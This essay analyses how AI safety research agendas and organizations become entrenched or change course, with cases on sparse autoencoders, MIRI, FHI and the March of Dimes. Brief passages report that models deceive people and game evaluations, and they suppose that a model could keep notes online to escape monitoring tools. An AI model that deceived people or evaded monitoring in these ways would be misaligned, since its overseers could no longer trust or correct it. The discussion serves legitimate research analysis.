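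Funders extend the lead of established agendas because they can judge proposals in them faster. Grantmakers are scarce and have little time for unfamiliar ideas. A proposal to extend a known method comes with earlier results, a standard benchmark and several experts who can comment on it. A proposal for a new method may have none of these, so a grantmaker spends longer on it and ends up less sure. Each rejection can be sensible even if a hundred of them leave the field with few alternatives. It is hard to tell how often this happens, since funders rarely publish the proposals they reject.

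Shared tools also make it easier to join an established agenda than to start a new one. In the first week, a student who joins an established agenda can download the software, run a standard benchmark and compare the score with published ones. Students who start something new have to build the software and the benchmark themselves, then persuade reviewers that the benchmark measures something meaningful.

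### Why large fields change their leading ideas slowly

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argued that when papers arrive too fast to read properly, reviewers judge each one by its relation to well-known work, and authors write papers that fit that work. They tested this on 90.6 million papers published from 1960 to 2014 in 241 subjects, with 1.8 billion citations. They measured a subject's size by the number of papers published in it each year.

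For each subject, they compared the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers in one year with the ranking in the next. A correlation of 1 would mean the order had not changed. The predicted correlation was 0.25 for a subject with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one with 100,000. Over the same range, the share of new papers that disrupted earlier work instead of developing it fell from 49% to 13%. Citations also became more concentrated. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the subject had about 10,000 papers a year and 16.7% when it had 100,000.

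Large subjects also tend to be old, which could explain part of the pattern. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans therefore compared each subject with itself over time and controlled for the calendar year. A tenfold increase in papers was then associated with a rise of only 0.09 in the correlation, about as much as 15 years of ageing. At that rate, growing from 1,000 papers to 100,000 would add 0.18, much less than the raw difference of 0.49. They also could not rule out the harmless explanation that a young field tries several approaches, finds a fruitful one and grows because of it.

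Their data offer some reassurance that early training does not fix how researchers work for life. A field's size at the time of writing affected authors' habit of citing the most famous papers 16 to 30 times more than its size when they entered it. Even veterans changed their habits as their fields grew. This evidence is mild, because citing habits are not the same as choice of topic.

AI safety is tiny compared with a field that publishes 100,000 papers a year, so these results give little reason to think that its leading ideas are already locked in. They are more relevant to a funding surge, which could increase the number of papers much faster than the number of experienced reviewers. The ideas leading at that point could be hard to displace, so the choice of early agendas matters more.

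Citations are an imperfect guide to whether a field is stuck. The same paper has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982, yet Chu and Evans acknowledge that few people would call the field stagnant. Much AI safety research also appears in blog posts that citation databases do not cover.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Famous researchers can unintentionally keep a field from changing. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while they were still active. It compared the 3,076 narrow subfields in which they had worked, over time, with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive. Because the two groups were on the same path before the deaths, a later difference between them is probably due to the deaths.

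After a star scientist died, papers by the star's former co-authors fell by about 21%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Within five years, the increase had offset the decline. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They took on its main questions but used newer ideas from other areas. The number of their papers that ranked in the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number of rarely cited papers did not rise.

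The stars had seldom blocked anyone directly. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that outsiders stayed away because they did not want to challenge a famous rival.

The star's allies also seem to have mattered. In the subfields of the most eminent stars, outsiders' papers rose by 14% where fewer of the star's co-authors had served on grant panels, but did not rise where more had. The second group of subfields was small, and the difference might have other causes. Still, it supports the suspicion that expert reviewers favour agendas they know.

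Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure. Life scientists mostly work in small, partly separate clusters, and AI safety has similar clusters. But the scientists who died had a median age of 61, and many had led their subfields for decades. Prominent people in AI safety often change jobs or opinions within a few years, so newcomers should not have to wait as long. However, leading AI safety researchers who mentor have direct control that the biomedical stars mostly lacked, because mentors choose who enters the field and what they work on first. In both fields, newcomers are probably reluctant to challenge leaders, but the 8.6% figure doesn't measure the size of the effect in AI safety.

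The new arrivals also wrote no more papers in total than before. They moved their effort from other subfields, so even a successful challenge to a dominant agenda reduces work elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues drew no conclusion about whether science as a whole gained.

### The case of sparse autoencoders

Interpretability is the attempt to understand what happens inside an AI model, and its recent history is a good test of whether an AI safety agenda can become fixed. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations. People can rarely interpret a single number, because the model spreads each concept across many numbers that also help represent other concepts.

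A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to translate these lists. It describes each list using only a few features from a large dictionary, and must then rebuild the list from that description. Researchers hoped each feature would match a concept people recognize, so that they could see what the model was processing by looking at the active features. The more ambitious hope was a complete inventory of a model's concepts that a safety team could search for signs of deception.

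The work on language models took off in 2023 and attracted a great deal of effort. In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed its two main goals as scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing more basic science on them. The team also released Gemma Scope, a set of trained sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. Anyone could type a sentence into the website Neuronpedia and see which features became active. SAEBench gave researchers a shared set of tests. In Arthur's model, tools and benchmarks like these make an agenda easier for the next person to join.

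*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) pointed out that, by early 2025, there were surprisingly few published cases of sparse autoencoders failing to help with a practical task. The favourable studies had each examined a single example in detail, and some had compared the method with weak alternatives.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, describes an effort to add one rigorous test of whether sparse autoencoders are useful. Sparse autoencoders repeatedly looked promising, but the advantage disappeared once the team worked hard on a simpler method for comparison. The two found this discouraging because they had wanted sparse autoencoders to win. They did the work as trainees of Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team and also mentors for MATS. Their work is a clear counterexample to the idea that trainees only extend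 their mentors' agendas, since it is some of the strongest evidence against a method Nanda's team had championed.

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, on Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, published negative results of their own. They wanted to detect harmful requests to a model, even when the requests included a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around the model's safety training. They compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes, a much simpler tool. To make a linear probe, researchers use labelled examples to find one weighted sum of the model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

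The team trained its detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The linear probes were almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector that used a single feature from a sparse autoencoder could not fit even the training examples. With about 20 features, it did well on the kinds of prompt in its training data but clearly worse on the new ones, where the team had expected sparse autoencoders to have an advantage. Extra training on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

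Sparse autoencoders did help the team find misleading patterns in its data, such as differences in formatting between the harmful and harmless examples. But other groups had also reported failures when using them to remove knowledge from models and steer their behaviour. Smith and colleagues gave basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority for the time being. They moved to comparing different versions of a model, studying models trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering. They also suspected that the interpretability community had "somewhat over invested" in sparse autoencoders.

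### A quick correction, or only part of one

The team at Google DeepMind changed course within about two years of the rise of sparse autoencoders, using evidence it had gathered itself. Shared tools made this easier. The team tested autoencoders from its own Gemma Scope release, and SAEBench had already turned another group's failed attempt to remove knowledge from a model into a standard test. Public tools can draw people to an agenda, but they also make it easier to show that the agenda isn't working.

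The change went further over the rest of 2025. In an interview with Wiblin (2025), Nanda no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models completely and saw interpretability as something to combine with other safety methods. That December, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that the team at Google DeepMind now chose problems close to practical safety goals and checked its progress on measurable tasks. Nanda cited, as one example, Anthropic's research on models that notice when someone is testing them, where a simple way of adjusting activations had worked better than more complex methods. The team called on other researchers to take the same approach.

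The wider field was divided. A month after the March results, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more interpretability research and predicted something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argued that years of effort had produced little insight because the basic assumption was wrong.

Work on sparse autoencoders continued in 2026. *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness* (DuPlessie, 2026) applied them to a model that learns by trial and error. Many of the features never became active, which DuPlessie took as a reason for more research on adapting the method. One workshop paper is weak evidence of lock-in, since trying an existing tool on a new kind of model takes little effort and is sometimes useful. Anthropic still offered fellowships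 in mechanistic interpretability in autumn 2026, but that field is broader than sparse autoencoders.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that the test on harmful requests was weak evidence about sparse autoencoders in particular, because even a perfect dictionary of a model's concepts might not make a better detector than a linear probe. Marks thought that when a method that needs no understanding of the model beats an interpretability method, people should usually lower their opinion of interpretability as a whole. On this view, giving up one technique but staying in interpretability is too small a correction.

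The DeepMind researchers replied that they based their decision on several failed applications and known flaws in the technique, as well as this test. One contributor had become more pessimistic about interpretability in general and now did little of it. The team's new approach also includes a lot of work outside mechanistic interpretability. But the team chooses problems partly by comparative advantage, which lies in the skills its members have already built. This is efficient, and it also means that past investment still influences what the team works on.

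Marks defended interpretability on other grounds, mainly that it could help supervise a model's reasoning when nobody has the data to isolate the part that matters. It might, for example, distinguish a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what its user believes, even without examples that separate the two. Marks had tried a similar approach on a classifier that guessed people's jobs from their biographies, using interpretability to remove its reliance on gender. Simply deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, so Marks became less confident that the approach would succeed on harder problems, but still thought the argument for it was sound.

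This looks like a fairly quick correction of a technique and a slower, partial rethinking of the agenda behind it. The conditions were unusually favourable. Harmful requests are easy to label, which made a fair comparison possible. The researchers worked for a large company that could give them other projects, and their jobs did not depend on sparse autoencoders. Changing course would have been harder for a nonprofit founded to develop the method, or for a group working on problems that arise only with much more capable AI, which could not run a comparable test today.

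### How much persistence is worth paying for

Some agendas need years of work before anyone can tell whether they will succeed. In the table of payoffs, agenda B is better than A only after more than 30 people have joined. A funder who compared them with 20 people on each would see a payoff of 12 for A and 10 for B, and would close B too early. A field that drops every disappointing method within two years would never find agendas like B.

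Sparse autoencoders may yet prove to be such a case. Smith and colleagues cautioned that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one. One known flaw is that a feature for a general concept can fail to respond to some examples because a more specific feature responds to them instead. A fairly small change to the training method, known as Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, greatly reduced that problem. Azoulay and colleagues also saw possible benefits in letting leading scientists control a new field. Shared assumptions and methods help people build on each other's results, and the prospect of shaping a field may encourage researchers to take risks.

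A field can continue an agenda without most of its researchers working on it. Ten people can keep improving a method while others try alternatives. Google DeepMind's team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool and left open the possibility of returning to them. The team lost little by pausing, because the code and trained models were still available.

A funder can also learn earlier by looking at how fast an agenda improves. In the table, the first ten researchers raise the payoff from B by 3, to 7, and the payoff from A by only 1, to 11. The funder can therefore see that B is improving faster while its payoff is still lower.

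Tying funding to progress works only if the funder measures the right thing. Researchers had been improving how accurately sparse autoencoders could rebuild activations from a small number of features, which was a standard measure of the method. Kantamneni and Engels suspected that this measure poorly predicted whether the method would help with practical tasks. A funder who relied on it could have seen steady progress and kept paying. Asking for a comparison with linear probes would have given the funder reason to cut back much sooner.

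## Why organizations outlive their purpose

A nonprofit founded to develop a single method can't move its researchers to other projects as easily as Google DeepMind did. Its staff, donors and name are tied to that method, so its leaders may continue the work after the reasons for it are gone. Sociologists have three explanations for this, and each suggests a different remedy.

### Three explanations

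The oldest explanation is goal displacement, a term from the sociologist Robert Merton. His essay on bureaucracy builds on Max Weber's picture of offices where trained experts sort cases into categories and apply general rules to each. The rules exist to serve some aim, but Merton argued that officials come to value following them for its own sake, so that "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value", and then struggle to adjust when circumstances change. Suppose a group that tests AI models aims to write forty reports a year because its reports help companies fix problems. If companies stop reading the reports but the staff still consider writing forty a success, the target has replaced the goal of helping companies fix problems.

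According to Michael Hannan and John Freeman's 1984 theory of structural inertia, organizations can become slow to change even when their members remember the original aim. Donors, clients and regulators prefer organizations that produce work of consistent quality and can account for how they did it. An organization achieves this by keeping its structure stable, which also makes it slow to change. Because the reliable organizations survive, the survivors tend to be slow to change.

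Later work formalized the theory. Hannan, Polos and Carroll (2002) derived in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited I* that an organization's risk of dying increases with the significance of a change and with the time it spends reorganizing. *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited III* adds that selection favours inertia more strongly when people are worse at foreseeing the consequences of change. These are theorems about a model, but some evidence from business supports them. As firms get older, their patents move into new technical areas more slowly. If the theorems apply to AI safety, where foresight is poor, a group that changes course risks its survival even when it is right to change.

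*Permanently Failing Organizations* (Meyer and Zucker, 1989) argues that an organization's performance and its persistence have separate causes, contrary to the economist's assumption that efficient organizations constantly replace inefficient ones. Owners and donors want results, while employees, suppliers and neighbours mainly want the organization to exist, because they depend on it for wages, contracts or services. While it does well, both groups want the same thing. When it does badly, owners and donors want to close or remake it, and the people who depend on it resist. If those people are strong enough, the organization stays open and keeps performing badly, even if everyone involved knows it is failing.

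A funder who suspects goal displacement can ask what a target is for and replace it. A new target won't help a group whose leaders already see the problem but fear losing their contracts during a year of retraining. They need money to cover the reorganization. If the staff are fighting to keep a failing organization open, severance pay and help finding new jobs may do more good than a new target or reorganization money.

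### Why charities rarely have to close

A firm that serves its customers badly loses sales. Its lenders eventually demand repayment, and its owners can sell it or close it and keep whatever remains. The people who use a charity's services usually don't pay for them, so its income may not fall when its work is poor. Nobody owns it, and no rival can buy it. If an American charity closes, its remaining assets must go to other charitable or public purposes, so board members who vote to close it gain nothing, and the staff lose their jobs.

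Donors can still stop giving, but most don't observe the work directly. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organizations win support by adopting the structures that society expects of them, whether or not those structures improve the work. An advisory board and a strategy document can reassure donors in this way, especially when results are hard to measure, as they often are in AI safety.

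Unlike most charities, AI safety groups get much of their money from one funder, Good Ventures. A charity with 100,000 small donors can lose hundreds of them with little effect, whereas an AI safety group may have to close if Good Ventures turns it down. This puts strong pressure on groups to stay useful, but only if grantmakers have time to scrutinize the groups they already support, and they are short of time. A funding surge would also weaken the pressure, because a group that lost its main funder could look for another among the new donors.

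### The March of Dimes after polio

President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio. Thousands of volunteers joined its campaign, the March of Dimes, and the foundation paid for much of the research behind Jonas Salk's vaccine. The vaccine proved effective in 1955, and new polio cases in the United States soon fell from tens of thousands a year to a handful.

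The foundation had met its goal and could have closed. The sociologist David Sills published a study of its volunteers in 1957. e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* describes the question they faced about what happens to people's energy and devotion once the job is done. In July 1958 the foundation's president, Basil O'Connor, announced that it would work to prevent birth defects. According to the March of Dimes, O'Connor had been preparing the next move for five years, so the planning began about two years before the vaccine succeeded.

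Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Marching to a Different Mission* reports that the foundation first broadened its mission and lost donations, volunteers and public support. It recovered after narrowing its work to birth defects. Philanthropy Roundtable still counts it among the largest charity fundraisers in the United States.

Sociologists call this goal succession, because the leaders had achieved their original aim and openly adopted a new one. Many people regard it as a success. The foundation had spent twenty years recruiting volunteers and learning to raise money, and a new charity for birth defects would have had to start from nothing. The foundation lost support during the change, as inertia theory would predict, but it was strong enough to survive.

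The survival of the March of Dimes doesn't show that continuing was the best choice. If it had closed in 1955, some of its donors and volunteers would have gone to other charities, and nobody can know what they would have achieved there. The case is better evidence about which resources an organization can redirect. Raising money to fight birth defects takes the same skills as raising it to fight polio, so the volunteers did not need retraining. An AI safety institute whose main asset is ten specialists in one technique would find a change of purpose much harder.

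### MIRI's changes of course

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety nonprofits, has changed direction several times. MIRI (2024) recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to making such AI safe. From about 2006 it built communities of people interested in extinction risks and clear reasoning. In 2013 it moved to agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how reasoning agents work, and in 2017 it began a more engineering-heavy research programme.

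In its 2017 programme, MIRI looked for a way to build AI that people could align, without using the training methods behind modern AI. Most of the work was secret. At the end of 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. They thought it was moving too slowly, given how soon powerful AI might arrive. Soares did not know whether it had failed because of the theory, MIRI's execution, or the difficulty of the problem.

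No funder forced this decision. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had given MIRI $4.38 million that year. Some of the programme's staff left because MIRI was moving away from the work that suited them. Others stayed and tried to rescue the research or started other experiments.

MIRI took longer to find a new plan than to give up its old one. It spent much of 2021 and 2022 looking, while supporting smaller research projects and debating AI risk with other researchers. Two years is a long time to search in a field where people expect powerful AI soon. According to MIRI (2025), its yearly spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022, so it spent at least $10.8 million over those two years. Not all of this was a cost of changing course, because MIRI also did other work, such as helping set up a shared office for other AI safety groups.

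Generous donations in 2020 and 2021 allowed MIRI to go six years without a fundraiser. Money like that can keep a failing organization going, because its leaders don't have to persuade anyone to keep funding it. But in MIRI's case, it may have made failure easier to admit. The leaders decided against a formal fundraiser in the winter of 2020 so they could make their case to donors once their plans were more solid, which a group with two months of savings could not have done.

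In 2023 MIRI's leaders made policy and public communication their main focus. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, said they had lost hope that technical solutions would arrive in time, while the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than expected. One colleague disagreed in a footnote, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength beyond the short term. A reader wondered whether people hired for their technical ability could do the new work.

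MIRI mostly hired new people for it. Its communications team had two people at the start of 2024 and hired three more by the end of April, according to Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*. By late 2025 the team had about seven full-time members, including Soares and Yudkowsky, and *MIRI newsletter 125* puts it at thirteen in 2026. MIRI also has a team that studies how governments could agree to halt AI development and check that others comply. *Announcing* (2026) lists six new papers from that team.

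MIRI's agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024, according to the organization's newsletter. Senior leaders had considered giving the team a new focus or letting it run independently under MIRI's legal umbrella before deciding to part ways. In the comments on the June 2024 newsletter, a MIRI employee wrote that the leaders as a group did not have enough hope in the research to keep supporting it, though the employee was glad the research existed.

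Abram Demski, a member of the team, described the aftermath in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*. The decision process, and then applications for grants and jobs, had taken up much of Demski's research time that year. Several people inside and outside MIRI advised Demski to continue the same research, and Demski mainly expected to do so. A network called AFFINE applied for money on behalf of several former members but received relatively little, and people went on applying separately. One commenter first thought the split was a bad mistake, but then decided that the researchers would be better off outside an organization that doubted their work.

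MIRI therefore changed direction much more completely than its researchers did. Its leaders, savings and reputation moved to the new work, while many of the specialists left and continued the old. If the specialists were right, it was good that their work survived the leaders' change of opinion. If the leaders were right, MIRI freed its money for better work, but not many researchers.

Donors have since supported the new strategy, but mostly through one large gift. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that a campaign with a $6 million target raised $3.4 million, including matching funds. More than half of its roughly 350 donors were new. Dustin Moskovitz then gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. MIRI's reserves roughly tripled. Its ability to fund its work now depends much less on whether the 350 campaign donors approve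 of that work.

### How the Future of Humanity Institute closed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005, with enough money for three years. It lasted nineteen years and did early work on extinction risks, AI safety and AI governance. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of its first researchers, shows that FHI was designed to change. Researchers had contracts of two or three years, and only about 30% received an offer to extend.

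Around 2010, FHI also began to wind down work on its main early subject, the ethics of enhancing humans, for example with drugs that improve thinking. It did so because AI and global catastrophes looked more important, even though academics and the public were still very interested in enhancement. A few members, including Sandberg, kept working on related questions. In 2021, FHI's AI governance team, by then its largest, left to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI and escape the rules of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy.

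The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had about 40 staff at its peak. Open Philanthropy awarded it £13.3 million in 2018, but much of that money was never spent. FHI's host faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring, and in 2020 it froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on April 16, 2024, according to its closing statement.

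Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, found fault with both the university and FHI. FHI staff needed 308 emails to get one small grant into their account after the funder and the university had approved it, which is much like the behaviour Merton described. But staff also travelled without risk assessments and left the faculty paying for a guest's phone card. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 and wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and neglected the institute's relationship with the university.

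In January 2023 a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public. The university suspended him, investigated, and concluded that August that he did not hold racist views. According to Bostrom, the university said that the email had played no part in FHI's closure and that the university lacked the capacity to manage the institute.

FHI's closure fits inertia theory better than it fits the explanation that its research failed. FHI produced original ideas but was unreliable at the administration its host cared about. The Global Priorities Institute, a similar group in the same faculty whose work was easier for other academics to assess, outlasted it. The case also shows a limit to Meyer and Zucker's theory. Staff and donors wanted FHI to continue, but the faculty controlled the contracts. People who depend on an organization can keep it open only if they have some power over its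 money, jobs or legal status.

Staff at the Future of Humanity Institute discussed saving it by hiring a chief executive, joining one of Oxford's colleges, transferring to the physics faculty or leaving the university. None of these happened, partly because people valued their connection with Oxford. Nick Bostrom, the institute's director, later wished it had closed in 2019 or 2020, when new rules and procedures were already slowing its work. This is a milder form of entrenchment, in which good researchers stay in an arrangement that no longer lets them work well.

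Most of the known outcomes for staff are good. Toby Ord moved to AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, Stuart Armstrong co-founded an AI safety start-up, and Sandberg joined a new research centre. Many who had left earlier work at AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. These people mainly lost the place where they had worked together and the years they spent on its decline. Sandberg judged that FHI had not outlived its time, but warned that organizations can end up using resources to perpetuate themselves.

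### Other closures and changes of direction

An AI company can close a safety team without closing anything else. OpenAI's superalignment team studied how to control AI far more capable than people. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024 after its heads, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike said that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" and moved to Anthropic. Fortune (2024) named eight other people who later left, including the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. That autumn, Miles Brundage resigned and OpenAI closed the team he led, which was preparing for very powerful AI. Neither closure followed a finding that the research had failed, and the researchers' skills were in demand elsewhere.

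Small groups have merged or changed topic without closing. The Effective Altruism Foundation and the Foundational Research Institute combined their work on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale, in the new Center on Long-Term Risk (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020). The centre had about ten full-time staff and prioritised conflict between advanced AI systems. In 2025, amid major leadership changes, it refocused on the personas that AI models adopt and on safe Pareto improvements, which are ways to bargain that leave no party worse off (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025). The second topic still concerns conflict, so researchers could probably use much of what they already knew. The centre then sought $400,000 to expand.

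Atlas Computing, another nonprofit, adopted a new strategy around the start of 2026. Miyazono (2026), in *Atlas Computing updates*, announced that Atlas would build organizations to deal with neglected problems in making society resilient to AI. The new strategy required new people, as it had at MIRI, so Atlas was recruiting "field strategists" and raising money.

### How much of this capacity could move

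In the earlier model, with the other numbers unchanged, building early is worth more than waiting only if the share of misdirected capacity that can move to better work at modest cost, r, is above about 0.49. The cases should help show whether real organizations exceed that threshold.

Few closures show whether people can leave a failed agenda for a better one, because most didn't result from people discovering that their work was misdirected. Oxford closed FHI for administrative reasons, and the OpenAI teams ended when the company's priorities changed. These cases show only that experienced people can find related work after a closure.

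MIRI's 2017 research programme is the clearest test. MIRI's leaders did change direction, and so did some staff, but MIRI never published how many. The search for a new main strategy also lasted into 2023, so it is debatable whether the setback was modest. If powerful AI is only two years away, capacity that takes two years to redirect cannot be redirected in time. FHI's move away from human enhancement went more smoothly, probably because it had only a few researchers at the time and had chosen people who could work across subjects.

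The sample is also biased, because groups usually announce a change of course but have nothing to announce when they carry on. Suppose twenty groups are pursuing agendas that turn out to be wrong. Six change course and explain why, and fourteen continue. Someone who reads only the announcements sees six failures and six corrections, and concludes that r is 1. If the groups are the same size, the true figure is 0.3. In the model, lowering r from 1 to 0.3 reduces the value of building early from 42 to about 17, below the 24 from waiting.

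Some corrections also go unpublicized, as when a group drops a project without writing about it or its researchers leave one at a time for better work. One commenter on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser argued that many organizations had changed direction after finding that a strategy was failing, without making flexibility a principle as MIRI does. If so, the published cases omit successes as well as failures, though they probably omit more failures, since leaders have good reason to publicize a change that went well.

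A funder could get a better estimate by listing every AI safety group it supported in 2018, asking independent reviewers which agendas had failed, and tracing what those groups' staff did next. The list would have to include groups that are still doing the same work.

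## When weak feedback is a reason and when it is an excuse

Independent reviewers asked which AI safety agendas had failed would often disagree, and some would say it was too early to tell. The problem is worst in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Feedback there is weak, meaning that researchers learn little, or learn late, about whether their work achieves its purpose. This is a real difficulty for careful groups, but groups making no progress can also use it as an excuse. A funder who can't tell the two kinds of group apart before a funding surge will probably give both more money after it.

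### Why researchers learn so little from their results

Alignment researchers want to know whether a very capable AI system would take a chance to escape human control, but they can't safely give it a real one, whereas an engineer can load a test bridge until it breaks. Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, researchers therefore have to study a substitute that they can measure, such as honesty, and guess whether good results on it carry over to the behaviour they care about.

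Success is also hard to see. If the next ten years pass without a disaster, that may be because safety research prevented one or because none was going to happen.

Some alignment research is much easier to judge than the rest. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith argues that much alignment research is ordinary empirical science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Conceptual work is harder to evaluate because the main way to check it is to think about it. Researchers took only about two years to find that sparse autoencoders were disappointing, because they could compare them with a simpler tool on the same data. They can't run that kind of comparison on a theory of how a superintelligent system would reason.

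Grantmakers face the same difficulty when they choose which research to fund. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* lists choosing between research directions as one of the tasks that lack clear criteria and on which people make systematic errors of judgement.

### Does trial and error work?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks researchers should concentrate on the cases where trial and error fails, because those are where the catastrophes happen. In most fields, people build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. If that works for AI, he argues, companies will do it anyway because their customers complain about faults, and humanity will probably survive without much help from alignment researchers.

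Wentworth gives the example of a software executive who pays developers to reduce error messages. The developers make the program fail silently, and the executive stops hearing about problems that customers still have. Wentworth believes that training AI models on people's ratings has the same effect, because it removes the faults that raters notice and leaves the ones they miss. Another example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. A test would have had to run for decades, on a large scale, to reveal its harm.

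A critic objected that Wentworth had considered only two cases, one where trial and error works and one where it doesn't. The critic argued that difficulty could be a matter of degree, and that research on today's methods could determine the outcome in the middle of the range. Wentworth replied that the middle cases are too rare to matter. The disagreement depends on how rare they are, which neither side could measure.

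Paul Christiano, then head of the Alignment Research Center, was more hopeful about testing in a 2022 discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture. Christiano argued that researchers can test most plans in parts, on models too weak to be dangerous. If a plan depends on understanding a model's internals, they can check whether they understand those of today's models. They can also study models that cheat to earn rewards, and measure whether a remedy works. Alfour expected such remedies to fail outside the laboratory. For example, a model with internet access could keep notes online, where tools that examine only its internals would miss them.

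Researchers now have more to test than they did in 2022. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) describes a meeting of over 300 researchers on evidence that leading models already deceive people and game evaluations. But good behaviour in present models is only mildly reassuring. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, considered most current models pretty well aligned but still called the problem unsolved. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes his colleague Jan Leike as saying that the field was still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman.

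For a funder, a failed test is more informative than a passed one. A method that catches deception in today's models may still miss it in stronger ones, but a method that fails now is unlikely to work later unless it relies on abilities that models don't have yet. So even a group that can't prove its method will work can usually look for evidence that it won't.

### The accusation

Critics who suspect AI safety organizations of hiding behind weak feedback could put their case like this:

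1. Nobody can tell whether an organization's work makes AI safer.
2. So funders judge the organization by its reputation.
3. Its reputation doesn't depend on whether the work succeeds.
4. So it can continue indefinitely without showing any impact.

The first step is true of the final outcome but not of many claims that organizations make along the way, such as that a test detects deceptive models or that AI companies use a tool.

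Good evidence supports the second step. In *GiveWell for AI Safety*, a writer for the crowdfunding site Manifund spent about 20 hours trying to compare AI safety charities and ended up unsure how to rank the six that were seeking donations. The writer also described donors who take a large funder's refusal as a bad sign, although large funders publish little of their reasoning. Critics rely on reputation too. Anonymous Omega, a group whose unnamed members review AI safety organizations, acknowledged that its doubts about Conjecture rested partly on the staff's limited research record.

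How much reputation depends on success varies a lot between groups. Sparse autoencoders lost standing after they did badly in public tests. Reputation can also come before success. Prominent people in the field endorsed Redwood Research, a nonprofit founded in 2021, at its launch because of its staff's abilities and values. According to Anonymous Omega's *Critiques of Prominent AI Safety Labs*, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) then supplied $20 million of the roughly $21 million Redwood received. One of Open Philanthropy's chief executives sat on Redwood's board, and many Open Philanthropy staff worked in an office that Redwood ran. Those ties gave the funder unusually good information about Redwood, but also reasons to be lenient.

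Redwood dropped its first main project, and MIRI gave up its 2017 research programme, so the last step of the argument goes too far if it means that organizations always continue. But both decisions depended on leaders who were willing to admit failure. Weak feedback removes much of the outside pressure to stop, so a funder has to know whether the people in charge would stop without that pressure.

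One year without visible results is only weak evidence that a group's work is worthless. Suppose half of all groups do valuable work, and that in any year 80% of the valuable groups and 95% of the worthless ones have no visible results. Each year without results multiplies the odds that a group is worthless by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. The probability rises from 50% to 54% after one year, 70% after five and 85% after ten, if the years are independent. They often aren't, since a group may spend ten years on a single hard problem. Still, weak feedback is a better excuse for one year without results than for ten, and a funder who relies only on visible results will take most of a decade to become confident.

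### Groups that avoid finding out

A dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum was about whether some organizations were weakening their own feedback. A critic accused several charities of measuring things like pledges signed or advice calls made, and losing sight of whether anyone benefited. One commenter doubted that any of them had consciously decided feedback was unimportant, and thought it more likely that staff forgot discouraging information and rewarded cheerful accounts without meaning to. When people imagine a bad result, they tend to picture the shame and forget that they could switch to something better.

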